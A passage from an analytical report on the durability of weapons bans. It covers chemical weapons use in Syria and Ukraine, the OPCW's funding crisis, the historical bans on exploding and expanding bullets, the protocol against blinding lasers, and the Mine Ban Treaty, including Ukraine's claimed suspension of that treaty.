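On 21 August 2013 Syrian government forces fired sarin into Ghouta, a rebel-held area near Damascus. Price puts the death toll at 1,400. President Barack Obama had called chemical weapons a red line, but the United States did not carry out the strikes it had threatened and instead agreed with Russia that Syria would join the Convention and disarm. Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, writes that the OPCW had verified the destruction of the declared stockpile by the following year.

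President Bashar al-Assad's forces continued to use chemical weapons after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Trench's *Remarks at the CWCC webinar on 'Reinforcing the Norm Against Chemical Weapons'* describes the use of sarin and the return of chlorine to the battlefield for the first time since the First World War. Chlorine is hard to control because industries everywhere need it and Syria could legally keep it for civilian use. Chemical weapons also had military value for Assad. Engelsberg Ideas' *Chemical weapons and war* argues that he was close to defeat in August 2013 and that the Ghouta attack stopped the rebel advance.

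The international response was stronger than it had been toward Iraq, but it was slow and divided. The UN and the OPCW set up a joint body to identify those responsible, but Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. OPCW members then gave the organisation its own power to assign blame. The United States bombed a Syrian airbase after a sarin attack in 2017 and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. In 2021 OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights.

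Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government began cooperating with the inspectors. The OPCW and the Syrian authorities uncovered a cache that Assad had never declared (Arab News, *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*, 2026). In July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's vote (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In August its teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). This was the first such destruction in Syria since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). On 26 November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

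The inspectors had long suspected that Syria's declaration was incomplete. But they could not find the weapons while the government was determined to hide them, and no member used its right to demand a challenge inspection.

### Poisonings and the war in Ukraine

In March 2018 a nerve agent almost killed the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English town of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The Conversation notes that the international response was swift and forceful, although this was an attempted assassination rather than a mass attack. More than twenty countries expelled Russian diplomats, and in 2019 OPCW members added this family of nerve agents to the treaty's control lists. After a similar agent poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020, 55 member states issued a joint statement, according to *OPCW*, The Trench's report on the members' 2021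 conference.

Most of the evidence from the war in Ukraine concerns tear gas. The Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. One reason is that troops under attack can't immediately tell tear gas from something deadlier and may retaliate with something worse. Tear gas can also drive soldiers out of their trenches and into gunfire, so it may contribute to deaths indirectly.

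UNN's *Украина передала странам — участницам Конвенции результаты расследования применения рф химических боеприпасов* (2026) reports Ukraine's count of more than 14,000 Russian chemical attacks. Independent findings cover far fewer cases. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) notes that the OPCW confirmed in 2024 that the tear gas CS had been used in Ukraine. The OPCW did not say who used it. The United States went further that year and accused Russia of also using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War.

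In November 2026 Ukraine published a 79-page investigation blaming Russian troops for one tear-gas attack in 2024. According to Vivdych (*Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026), the OPCW found that Ukraine's handling of evidence met its standards, and 35 countries and the European Union welcomed the report. Russia's envoy replied that it relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. Russia also says it regularly sends the OPCW evidence of Ukrainian chemical attacks (RIA Novosti, *Россия передает ОЗХО данные о применении ВСУ химикатов, рассказал постпред*, 2026). More than 30 countries called on Russia to stop using toxic chemicals and riot control agents in the war (Fenbert, *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents*, 2026).

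E-International Relations warns that the exception for police could weaken the ban, mainly because of drugs that incapacitate people. Russian forces pumped one into a Moscow theatre in 2002 to end a siege, and it killed at least 125 hostages. States that develop such drugs for police work could later find reasons to use them in counter-terrorism and civil wars, where the line between policing and warfare is unclear.

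### The OPCW in late 2026

The OPCW is short of money at a time when it has more to investigate. In October 2025 its director-general expressed great concern about the growing number of alleged chemical attacks worldwide (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025). A year later the organisation lacked a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full contribution. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, planned to pause operations in December and that the destruction work in Syria might have to stop. Koblentz adds that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

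Old chemical weapons are also still in the ground. In November 2026, China complained that Japan had missed its deadlines for destroying the munitions the Japanese army abandoned in China (Xinhua, *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons*, 2026).

### Did the taboo help Syria?

Price argued in 2013 that the gas attack at Ghouta was strengthening the taboo. Both sides in the war denied using gas, which implied that no one who wanted to be accepted as a legitimate government could admit to it. The attack caused widespread outrage, Syria joined the Convention, and other states did not rush to use gas themselves. Price also thought the taboo had done some practical good, because the gas attack had led to meaningful action by other countries when about 100,000 deaths from other weapons had not.

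In *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo*, Bentley (2016) argues that politicians used the taboo to advance their own policies and that applying it to Syria made the crisis worse. Bentley calls it a failed taboo and says it falsely ranks chemical weapons as worse than other ways of killing. In reply to Price, the political scientist Charli Carpenter raised a related worry that the focus on gas might have made conventional atrocities easier to commit, but agreed with Price that this needed evidence.

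Later events weaken part of Price's case. Price wrote that there were at least some limits "whose violation won't be tolerated", but Assad went on using chlorine and sarin for years. However, Price and Bentley are partly answering different questions. A taboo can be strong enough to shape what governments say and do, and still do little to help people caught in a war, or even harm them.

Denials can't settle the dispute, because a government may deny a gas attack out of shame or only to avoid sanctions. Records of what governments were planning before the disarmament deal would be more useful. Price says that no country was contemplating intervention before the chemical attacks. If archives show that governments had plans to protect Syrian civilians and dropped them once Assad agreed to give up his gas, Bentley's case becomes much stronger. If there were no such plans, the taboo can hardly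 have displaced them. It would also help to know whether conventional attacks on civilians rose more after the deal than the course of the war would explain.

A government's willingness to punish a friendly state for using chemical weapons is a good test of whether the taboo still holds. Most governments did not punish Iraq for using them in the 1980s, and Russia did not punish Syria.

### Durability since 1925

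Membership is close to universal. The Convention has 193 parties, and Israel, Egypt and North Korea are the most important states outside it.

Restraint in using chemical weapons has depended heavily on whether the victim could retaliate in kind. Since 1918, no major power has used lethal gas on a large scale against an enemy that could. The Ethiopians, Chinese, Iranians, Kurds and Syrians who were gassed could not. If the reports of chloropicrin use in Ukraine are correct, it would be the most serious exception to this pattern, although neither side has used nerve agents or mustard gas on the battlefield there.

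Responses to violations have grown stronger since the 1980s, when Iraq suffered almost no penalty. Syria faced investigations, air strikes and the loss of its vote, but these measures did not stop the attacks.

The prohibition has recovered well from major violations, and it became much stricter after Halabja. Inspectors in Syria made real progress only after the government changed. It is too early to know whether the use of tear gas in Ukraine will spread to other wars.

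## Expanding bullets and blinding lasers

The bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers are much narrower than the ban on gas. Each forbids one way of injuring a soldier and leaves armies other ways to disable the same soldier. Neither provides for inspections. An army that complies gives up little, so it is unclear how much armies hold back because of the rule and how much because they have little reason to use these weapons.

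### The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868

In 1863 the Russian army introduced a rifle bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, designed to blow up enemy ammunition wagons. Several other European states also developed exploding bullets. Trobec (2026) reports in *Old Laws, New Bullets* that in 1867 the Russians modified their bullet to explode in soft tissue as well. The Russian government feared that soldiers in the heat of battle would fire the modified bullet at men and horses.

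Tsar Alexander II asked other governments to renounce the bullet, and sixteen states sent delegates to St Petersburg. Prussia wanted them to consider other weapons as well. Britain objected that nobody could foresee future inventions, but it also had a more selfish reason. Its army was smaller than those of the other great powers, and it relied on wealth and technology to compensate. Russia hoped to keep exploding bullets for use against wagons, but nobody could expect a soldier under fire to save them for wagons. The delegates therefore banned all exploding or inflammable projectiles lighter than 400 grams.

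Trobec calls this weight an arbitrary line between rifle and artillery ammunition. Artillery shells stayed lawful, although they also tore soldiers apart. The delegates reasoned that a rifle bullet normally hits one person, who is out of the fight whether or not the bullet explodes, while a shell can disable many.

The declaration applied only in wars between its parties. Trobec quotes the historian Scott Keefer, who concludes that humanitarian concern was not its main purpose, since it left most of the world's people unprotected. Trobec gives more weight to the preamble, which justified the ban on humanitarian grounds. Both can be right if the delegates cared about the suffering of one another's soldiers but not anyone else's.

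The 400-gram limit became impractical once armies needed to shoot down aircraft, because small explosive rounds work well against aircraft. States came to accept such rounds for that purpose. The ICRC now words the customary rule more narrowly, as a ban on firing at people with bullets that explode inside the human body.

### The dum-dum bullet

In 1874 Sweden proposed extending the ban to soft lead bullets, which spread out in the body and cause similar wounds. The proposal failed because most continental armies used such bullets and could not afford to replace them. In the 1880s France introduced smokeless powder, whose greater force required bullets with a hard metal jacket. Jacketed bullets kept their shape and often left small, clean wounds, so some people called them humanitarian. Trobec argues that a ban on expanding bullets became possible only then. Every modern army had now adopted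 an alternative, for reasons unrelated to the law.

British soldiers in India complained that the new bullets passed through attackers without stopping them. In the mid-1890s the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, cut back the jacket at the tip of the bullet to expose the soft core. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* explains that the original bullet transferred only about 20 per cent of its energy to the body, while the dum-dum flattened and transferred about 80 per cent. The dum-dum therefore caused far worse wounds, although the rifle was no more powerful.

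Britain's use of expanding bullets in India and Sudan caused outrage. In *When is a bullet too deadly to use?*, Abbenhuis (2026) identifies this outrage as the reason for the ban that followed. In *Humanitarian bullets and man-killers*, Abbenhuis, Bogdan and Wordsworth attribute the ban largely to "a media spectacle" that dwelt on the ghastly wounds.

The German surgeon Paul von Bruns added to the outcry by firing expanding bullets into animal carcasses at Tübingen. British doctors replied that he had used soft-nosed hunting bullets, which differed from the dum-dum. They were right about his bullets, but arsenals in Britain were making others with similar effects.

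### The Hague debate of 1899

The Swiss and Dutch delegations raised the subject of expanding bullets at the Hague peace conference. Britain's military delegate, Major General Sir John Ardagh, defended the dum-dum as a necessity of colonial war. He said that a "civilized" soldier hit by a small bullet would lie down and wait for the stretcher-bearers, but that a "fanatical barbarian" would keep charging and might cut off your head before you could explain that he was breaking the rules. The Russian delegate Arthur Raffalovich answered that such distinctions offended the humanitarian spirit of the age. In private, a Dutch delegate said that his country's army preferred fully jacketed bullets in its own colonial wars because they went through the stockades its enemies sheltered behind.

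Britain voted against the *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* because it wanted to keep the bullets available for a war in Europe, possibly to break up cavalry and bayonet charges. Ardagh's colonial argument does not explain the vote. The declaration binds its parties only "in the case of a war between two or more of them", so Britain could have signed it and gone on using dum-dums against Afghans and Sudanese. Ardagh acknowledged this afterwards. He wrote that he would have been content to accept the restriction if he had not doubted whether the ordinary British bullet was good enough even for "civilized warfare".

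The other governments also stood to gain from a ban. Few armies besides Britain's used expanding bullets in combat, so these governments could take credit for a humane measure and deprive a rival of a weapon it valued, while giving up almost nothing themselves. British commentators complained of this. Chas argues that ethics and military interests together produced the ban, and the record supports that view. Rivalry explains why the other powers agreed so readily, but many weapons gave one power an advantage, so the horror in the newspapers better explains why the delegates singled out this one.

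The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, objected that nobody had proved the dum-dum needlessly cruel. He also thought somebody might invent a bullet that expanded evenly without causing cruel wounds. The United States therefore proposed a general rule against bullets that inflict unnecessary injury. Other delegates answered that armies would disagree about what counted as unnecessary, and that a vague rule would be easier to break.

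The delegates chose a technical description. The declaration forbids bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those whose jacket has cuts in it or does not cover the whole core. An officer can check a captured cartridge against that description without waiting for a surgeon's report. The conference adopted the text by 22 votes to 2, with Britain and the United States against and Portugal abstaining.

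### Why Britain gave way

Within months Britain was at war with the Boers in South Africa. It went back to ordinary jacketed bullets, and hardly any British newspaper defended the dum-dum while the war lasted. Britain accepted the declaration in 1907, under a new Liberal government that wanted a reputation for supporting arms control. The army was still worried about facing an enemy whose bullets had more stopping power, so it recommended signing only if every other state accepted the ban too. Both stigma and reciprocity therefore influenced the decision.

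Armies soon had a bullet that wounded just as badly without breaking the ban. 1914-1918-online's *Expanding Bullets* (2015) reports that France adopted pointed bullets in 1899, Germany in 1905, Russia in 1908 and Britain in 1911. A pointed bullet is heaviest at the back, and only its spin keeps it flying nose first. When it enters a body, it often turns over, doing damage that is arguably worse than a dum-dum's. Armies chose the shape because it flew better, and few people in 1914 knew what it did to flesh. Britain had accepted the ban four years before it adopted pointed bullets, so they cannot explain its change of mind, but they help explain why armies have since had so little reason to return to expanding rifle bullets.

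### Accusations in the First World War

As soon as the First World War began, soldiers and newspapers blamed dum-dums for wounds that these pointed bullets had caused. Germany accused France, on flimsy evidence, of using illegal ammunition. It also falsely claimed that a part of the British rifle was a tool for snapping the tips off bullets.

One German complaint was better founded. Britain had issued a flat-nosed, unjacketed revolver bullet designed to stop a man. It hastily withdrew this bullet from the front but, according to 1914-1918-online, kept other unjacketed revolver cartridges that were also likely to expand. Several armies, including the German army in Africa, fired plain lead bullets from old rifles. These bullets could cause worse wounds than any pistol, but people accepted that the Hague rules did not cover them.

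The Allies accused Austria-Hungary of breaking the older declaration of 1868. Its army did issue an exploding bullet, officially to help gunners judge distance by the flash. An inquiry into atrocities in Serbia published photographs of wounds from such bullets. It remains unclear how widely soldiers fired them at people or whether their superiors approved.

By then "dum-dum" had become an insult. Abbenhuis describes how people used it to denounce enemies, criminals and brutal governments, even though hunters and police forces everywhere used expanding bullets. The stigma applied to using the bullets in the wrong setting, above all war, and never to the bullets themselves.

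### The law today and the American position

The Rome Statute of 1998, which created the International Criminal Court, made the use of expanding bullets in international conflicts a war crime. In 2010 its members extended the crime to civil wars. They recorded their understanding that the crime covers only someone who uses the bullets to uselessly aggravate suffering or wounds. This limit matters in civil wars, where the same troops may both fight rebels and free hostages.

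British, Australian and Canadian military manuals treat expanding bullets as illegal. The US Defense Department disagrees. Its 2015 legal manual cites Crozier's 1899 objection and holds that expanding bullets are unlawful only if they are designed to cause superfluous injury. A 2013 review by the Defense and State Departments had confirmed that the United States does not regard the 1899 rule as customary law.

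The disagreement is smaller in practice. American forces use jacketed bullets in most of their rifles, partly because expanding ones can cause malfunctions. The United States also checks new ammunition against the principle of unnecessary suffering. In 2010 its special operations forces and Marine Corps adopted a new rifle cartridge, and the Small Arms Defense Journal reports that a second government's legal review also approved it. The journal presents this as a clarification of what the 1899 declaration allows, which suggests that American ammunition is still judged against the declaration, even though the United States is the main dissenter and never joined it.

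The American position has practical consequences for pistols. In 2015 the Defense Department opened a competition for a new service pistol able to fire expanding bullets. The army chose a winner in 2017 and bought both hollow-point and ordinary cartridges for it. A hollow-point bullet has a cavity in its tip that makes it spread on impact, so it is less likely to pass through its target and hit someone behind.

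The bullet's energy determines whether this ammunition defeats the purpose of the ban. The .303 dum-dum left the barrel with about 3,100 joules, against about 490 for a common police pistol round. *Permitted for law enforcement purposes* quotes a medical estimate that, even with surgical care, a 500-joule wound to the abdomen kills about 12 per cent of people, and a 3,000-joule wound kills more than 50 per cent and perhaps nearer 90. The article concludes that police bullets violate the letter of the declaration but respect its spirit. The same reasoning would apply to a soldier's pistol, but the 1899 text makes no exception for low-powered bullets. A state that excuses itself on these grounds replaces a clear rule with a judgement about wounds.

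Others have asked for expanding bullets in weapons other than pistols. Some American special forces soldiers complained that their standard rifle bullet was ineffective at close range, where most urban fighting takes place. Supporters of expanding bullets also say that soldiers need them to stop suicide bombers instantly. This argument is close to Ardagh's, but without his racial language.

### Would a rule about wounds work better?

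The declaration describes how a bullet is built, which is only a rough guide to the injury it causes. Some lawful bullets tumble and cause terrible wounds, and comparatively little harm comes from some of the forbidden ones. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, found that following the strict wording does not always prevent very large wounds, which is the treaty's purpose.

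In 1995 Switzerland proposed regulating bullets by their wounding effect. Its draft protocol would have banned bullets that, when fired from 25 metres or more, transferred over 20 joules per centimetre to the body in the first 15 centimetres of their path. States did not adopt it. This rule would have fit the law's purpose much better than the 1899 rule, since it would have covered tumbling bullets and exempted weak expanding ones. But it would have required laboratory tests and an agreed substitute for human tissue, and might have forced some armies to replace their standard ammunition. The 1899 rule avoided these difficulties because most armies already complied when states signed it.

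### Durability of the bullet ban

Few states are formally party to the 1899 declaration, but customary international law extends its rule to states that never joined. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists both Russia and Ukraine as parties, so the treaty itself covers the largest current war in Europe.

Restraint in war has been good by the standards of weapons law. In 2003 Coupland and Loye knew of allegations but no proven violations, and in that sense considered the declaration effective. But Lena Trabucco, writing for the Hoover Institution, calls the precedent fragile without enforcement and notes that many colonial powers argued that the declaration protected only European nations. This is a strong objection to the declaration's justice but weaker evidence that states violated it, because its terms excluded wars against peoples who had not joined.

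Governments accused of using expanding bullets have usually denied it or, in the British case of 1914, withdrawn the ammunition. The United States is the exception, since it openly defends its pistol bullets as lawful. If other armies did the same and then extended the reasoning to rifles, the rule would be at risk. So far the law has become stricter. The original declaration covered only wars between its signatories, but using expanding bullets is now a war crime in civil conflicts too.

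### The campaign against blinding lasers

Armies became interested in lasers in the 1960s and today use them to measure distances and guide bombs. A strong enough beam can also destroy a person's sight from far away, silently and at the speed of light. When diplomats first discussed such weapons in the 1970s, they considered them a future problem, less urgent than napalm.

Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986 with a draft resolution at the international conference of the Red Cross. They argued that blinding soldiers with lasers already violated the rule against unnecessary suffering. Most governments knew nothing about the technology and thought it was science fiction. The two countries also took the matter to the UN General Assembly, and the ICRC began collecting evidence.

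Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings on blinding lasers with military, medical, legal and technical experts. Human Rights Watch's 2015 memorandum *Precedent for Preemption* draws on the reports of those meetings and presents the laser ban as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons. The medical case against the lasers was that the blindness would be permanent and that doctors could neither treat it nor replace lost sight artificially. Because people get most of their information about the world through sight, victims would also be likely to suffer depression and isolation. Several participants in the meetings called weapons designed to blind "socially unacceptable".

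The experts also appealed to military self-interest. Blinding lasers would be light and easy to carry, and the ICRC later told diplomats that one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. Participants thought terrorists, criminals and repressive governments would inevitably get them. The report of the 1991 meeting estimated that rich countries would keep the weapons to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch believes this argument helped persuade armed forces that they would be safer if nobody had blinding lasers than if everybody did.

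The campaign had no laser victims to show, so it compared lasers to gas. In 1994 the ICRC published a pamphlet called *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?*, and its publicity used photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The comparison attached the stigma of gas to a weapon that few people had heard of. If anything, it understated the harm lasers would do, since most soldiers blinded by mustard gas recovered their sight.

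Early in 1995, manufacturers advertised two types of laser suitable for blinding people. Doswald-Beck of the ICRC thought the advertisements helped end the indifference of ministries that had expected such weapons only in the distant future, if ever. The ICRC warned that companies were about to manufacture and export these weapons on a large scale. Human Rights Watch reported that year that China and the United States were developing lasers intended to damage eyesight.

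The United States also reversed its position in 1995. The Defense Department had opposed a ban, and human rights groups had lobbied it hard. Defense Secretary William Perry then announced a policy against using lasers to blind people and supported the negotiations, and the department cancelled its research programme. It still insisted on keeping lasers that might blind someone by accident. States adopted the protocol in Vienna in October.

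### What "specifically designed" leaves lawful

France and Germany wanted to ban deliberate blinding as a method of war, whatever device a soldier used. Britain and the United States would accept only a ban on weapons built for that purpose. The American version prevailed in a closed meeting. Protocol IV therefore forbids armies to use laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause "permanent blindness to unenhanced vision". The ban applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions.

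Each part of that wording leaves something out:

- Range-finders and lasers that guide bombs remain lawful because their makers designed them for other work.
- Dazzlers, which overwhelm a person's sight for a short time, remain lawful because their effect is not meant to be permanent.
- Lasers that burn out the sensors of tanks or missiles remain lawful even if they sometimes blind the people operating those sensors. The protocol expressly excludes such incidental blinding, though it also requires armies to take precautions against it.
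- "Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It does not include an eye behind binoculars or a telescopic sight, which concentrate the beam.

States would not have agreed to the ban without these gaps. Japan wanted to protect the use of lasers for guidance and measurement, and the United States wanted to protect their use for targeting, range-finding and countering optical devices. Sweden, which had started the campaign, said that no modern armed force, including its own, would accept losing access to laser technology. Natalie Nunn, writing for the Lieber Institute, praises the ban for singling out an unacceptable effect while preserving legitimate uses.

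A design test is weak because whether a laser dazzles or blinds can depend on its power and distance. A beam that dazzles someone a kilometre away may injure the eyes of someone much closer. An investigator who examined the device would still have to show what its designers intended. Protocol IV offers no physical test like the one in the 1899 declaration on bullets, which describes visible features such as a jacket that does not cover the core.

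### Reports since 1995

Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that armies had never produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. The claim about production seems to conflict with the weapons advertised in 1995, unless it refers only to large-scale production.

Several governments have since complained about lasers aimed at their crews. In 2018 the US Defense Department said that lasers from the Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard accused a Chinese ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a military-grade laser, and China said its crew had used a harmless pointer and a speed detector. Britain said in November 2025 that a Russian spy ship had pointed lasers at the pilots of a surveillance aircraft.

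None of these complaints alleged permanent blindness, and all three incidents took place outside open war, so they do not show that anyone broke Protocol IV. But they do show that states find it useful to point lasers at people's eyes and that the ban has not made this unthinkable.

### How much does non-use prove?

Scharre and Lamberth say that the ban on permanently blinding lasers has worked "remarkably well to date". Lasers have not blinded large numbers of soldiers in battle, but that would also be true if the ban had no effect and armies had never wanted the weapon. To credit the ban, one has to show that some army would have used the weapon without it.

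There is evidence of demand for blinding lasers. The United States paid for research, China was developing lasers to injure eyesight, and sellers expected customers. Governments at the time also took the danger of wide exports seriously. American officials cancelled work under political pressure just before a round of negotiations, so the campaign probably changed what the United States did.

There is also good reason to doubt that armies would have relied on such lasers. The beam reaches only what the operator can see, and a rifle can disable the same enemy. Blinding might have been useful against pilots and gunners, but lasers that attack their sensors have much of the same effect and remain legal. Advanced armies also had more eyes and optics to lose than their enemies did. They could have given up the weapon for these reasons alone, in which case the protocol recorded a decision they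 had largely made already.

The campaign probably mattered most before 1995, when it stopped programmes while they were small, and the weapon's limited value has probably kept temptation low since. Internal records could test this. Records showing that officers had asked for blinding lasers and lawyers had refused would be strong evidence that the protocol restrained them. Records showing that officers had dropped their requests because of cost or poor performance would suggest that it didn't. An even better test would be a war in which one side had a working blinding laser, a clear use for it and no fear of retaliation in kind.

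### Durability of the laser ban

All five permanent members of the Security Council have joined Protocol IV. China welcomed its adoption as the first ban on an inhumane weapon before the weapon had been used. This overlooked the 1899 declaration against gas shells, though Protocol IV has had a much better record than that declaration did.

The evidence on restraint in war is favourable but weak, for the reasons above. The bullet ban is better evidence, because Britain had used dum-dums in battle, thought them valuable and then gave them up.

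The complaints about dazzling offer limited evidence of how states would respond to a violation. China denied causing eye injuries in 2018 and described its device as harmless in 2023, rather than defending a right to impair people's sight. This suggests that harming eyes with lasers carries some stigma even where the protocol does not apply. No war has yet tested whether other states would punish an army that deliberately blinded enemy soldiers, or would build the same weapon themselves.

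## Landmines

Armies that gave up expanding bullets or blinding lasers had other ways to do the same job, but anti-personnel mines were harder to replace. Because the victim sets off the mine, a small force can use a minefield to slow attackers along a wide front. The mines also stop enemy troops from removing anti-tank mines by hand.

Anti-personnel mines were also cheap, and most armies already had them. Landmine Monitor counts more than 50 countries that have made them, and it records a 2024 online advertisement pricing simple ones in Ukraine at about $2.50 each. In 1997 the Norwegian Nobel Committee estimated that probably more than 100 million were in the ground, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

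Unlike blinding lasers, mines were already killing and maiming civilians every day, often years after a war ended. In 1992 six organisations, some of which cleared mines or treated the wounded, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and called for a complete ban.

### The compromise of 1996

States first tried to agree on stricter rules under the CCW, which works by consensus, and produced the amended Protocol II in 1996. It requires anti-personnel mines to contain enough metal for a detector to find them. An army may lay long-lasting mines only in areas that it marks, fences and watches. Elsewhere it must use mines that destroy or disable themselves, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. States could postpone some of these duties for nine years.

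The protocol suited rich armies, which could afford self-destructing mines, and it gave soldiers and villagers no simple way to tell a legal mine from an illegal one. But it binds Russia, the United States, India and Pakistan, none of which has accepted anything stricter.

### The Ottawa process

In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa to discuss strategy. At the end he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished ban. Small and middle-sized countries that already wanted a ban then worked out the text with the campaigners, outside the CCW and free of its vetoes. Campaigners against autonomous weapons now cite this route as a model.

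President Bill Clinton had championed a ban early on, but, as Abramson notes, the United States argued that it still needed mines in Korea. The other delegations refused to make an exception and adopted the treaty on 18 September 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. That December, 122 countries signed it in Ottawa, and it took effect on 1 March 1999. Global Rift quotes the Canadian parliament's library, which calls this the fastest entry into force of any multilateral arms treaty.

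The speed had drawbacks. Egypt and Iran still complain that the negotiators worked outside the UN, and the governments that had blocked a ban in the CCW felt no obligation to accept one written without them.

### How the Mine Ban Treaty works

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines, and they may not attach reservations. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten. Members may keep some mines for training, and 62 do.

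The treaty bans mines that explode from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. It does not ban anti-vehicle mines or devices that a soldier fires by remote command. This line is clearer than the design test for blinding lasers, but some weapons can fall on either side of it, depending on how they are set off. Landmine Monitor gives the example of the Russian MON series, which the treaty allows when a soldier fires the mine by command but bans when the mine is rigged with a tripwire.

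Each member files a yearly report on its stocks, minefields and clearance, but there are no routine inspections. Members may ask one another for explanations or vote to send a fact-finding mission. Researchers from the campaign compare the official reports with other evidence and publish the results in Landmine Monitor.

This unofficial monitoring is good at finding violations but cannot stop them. In its April 2025 transparency report, Ukraine said it produces no anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor compared that claim with social media posts in which Ukrainian groups raised money to print 10,000 of them for drones to drop. Greece should have destroyed its stockpile by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010, but neither has finished. Clearance deadlines have slipped too. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists 32 members that still have mines to clear, 26 of which have been clearing them for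 20 years or more.

A member may leave the treaty on six months' notice. If it is at war when the six months end, it stays bound until the war is over. This clause prevents governments from dropping the ban just when they are most tempted to use mines. It also gives a government that expects an invasion a reason to leave while still at peace.

### What changed before 2022

The treaty had 164 members by the end of 2017. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, so the treaty removed weapons that armies already had. Global Rift reports that 99 states had land contaminated by anti-personnel mines in 1999, compared with 57 states and areas in 2024.

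Recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013. Wars in countries such as Syria, Yemen and Afghanistan then pushed the number up again, to more than 7,000 in 2020, or about 19 a day. These totals include people hurt by anti-vehicle mines and unexploded shells, so they measure the treaty's effect only roughly.

Open trade in anti-personnel mines had almost stopped by the mid-1990s. The United States suspended its exports in October 1992, five years before the treaty. The campaign and national decisions therefore caused some of the change, and the treaty then made it permanent for its members.

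The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that the treaty also changed the behaviour of states that never joined. There is good evidence for this. Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States, none of which has joined, have stopped making the mines. Support for the yearly UN resolution on the treaty grew from 142 votes in 1997 to 173 in 2024. Singapore votes for it, although it has not joined the treaty and defends a state's right to acquire mines.

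The most telling case is the United States, which refused to sign the Ottawa Convention but later used its text to define what American forces could do. In 2014 the United States gave up producing anti-personnel mines. President Donald Trump reversed this policy in 2020, and President Joe Biden restored it in June 2022. Outside Korea, Biden's policy also ruled out helping anyone do what the convention prohibits.

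But the United States had other reasons for restraint. It fought most of its wars far from home, with air power and guided weapons, and seldom needed to hold a long front with few troops. It also kept its exception for Korea, where it expected to need mines. Other non-members changed little. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since Landmine Monitor began publishing in 1999. Bower's argument therefore holds best for non-members that did not badly need mines.

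### Mines in the war in Ukraine

Russia has used anti-personnel mines on a large scale since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It scatters one newer type, the POM-3, from rockets or trucks, and the mine explodes when its sensor detects footsteps. Human Rights Watch verified footage of Russian drones dropping small plastic mines in residential parts of Kherson, and one resident said some arrived in plastic bags, possibly to disguise them. By February 2026 Ukraine classed about 132,000 square kilometres, more than a fifth of the country, as possibly contaminated by mines and other explosives.

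Russia is a party to the amended Protocol II, which forbids aiming mines at civilians. Russia's conduct in Kherson suggests that signing a treaty is not enough to restrain a great power.

Ukraine joined the Mine Ban Treaty but began the war with almost 3.4 million mines that it should already have destroyed. In 2022 rockets scattered mines over Russian-occupied Izium, causing at least 11 civilian casualties. Human Rights Watch and a UN commission of inquiry found evidence pointing to Ukrainian forces. Ukraine replied that it was complying with the treaty and opened an investigation, but has not reported the result.

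By 2025, about two years after promising to investigate, Ukrainian officials were openly justifying the use of landmines. The deputy director of the country's Humanitarian Demining Center told *Le Monde* that "moral considerations have no place when defending oneself". Ukrainian units also posted videos of drones dropping mines on Russian trenches.

### Ukraine's claim to have suspended the treaty

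On 18 July 2025 Ukraine notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty until the end of the war. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and Ukraine could not withdraw because it was already at war.

Ukraine's lawyers relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in rare cases lets a state suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. They argued that Ukraine had joined the ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it, and that Russia had broken that promise by invading.

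Landmine Monitor and Human Rights Watch answer that the treaty applies "under any circumstances" and that Ukraine knew this when it joined. A treaty written for wartime can hardly lapse because a war has begun. They also argue that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out Ukraine's argument during an armed conflict. This objection is weaker, because Article 73 provides only that the convention does not prejudge questions arising from the outbreak of hostilities. The Mine Ban Treaty's own text is a stronger basis for objecting. If a state at war may not withdraw, it makes little sense to let it achieve the same result by calling the step a suspension.

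### The five withdrawals

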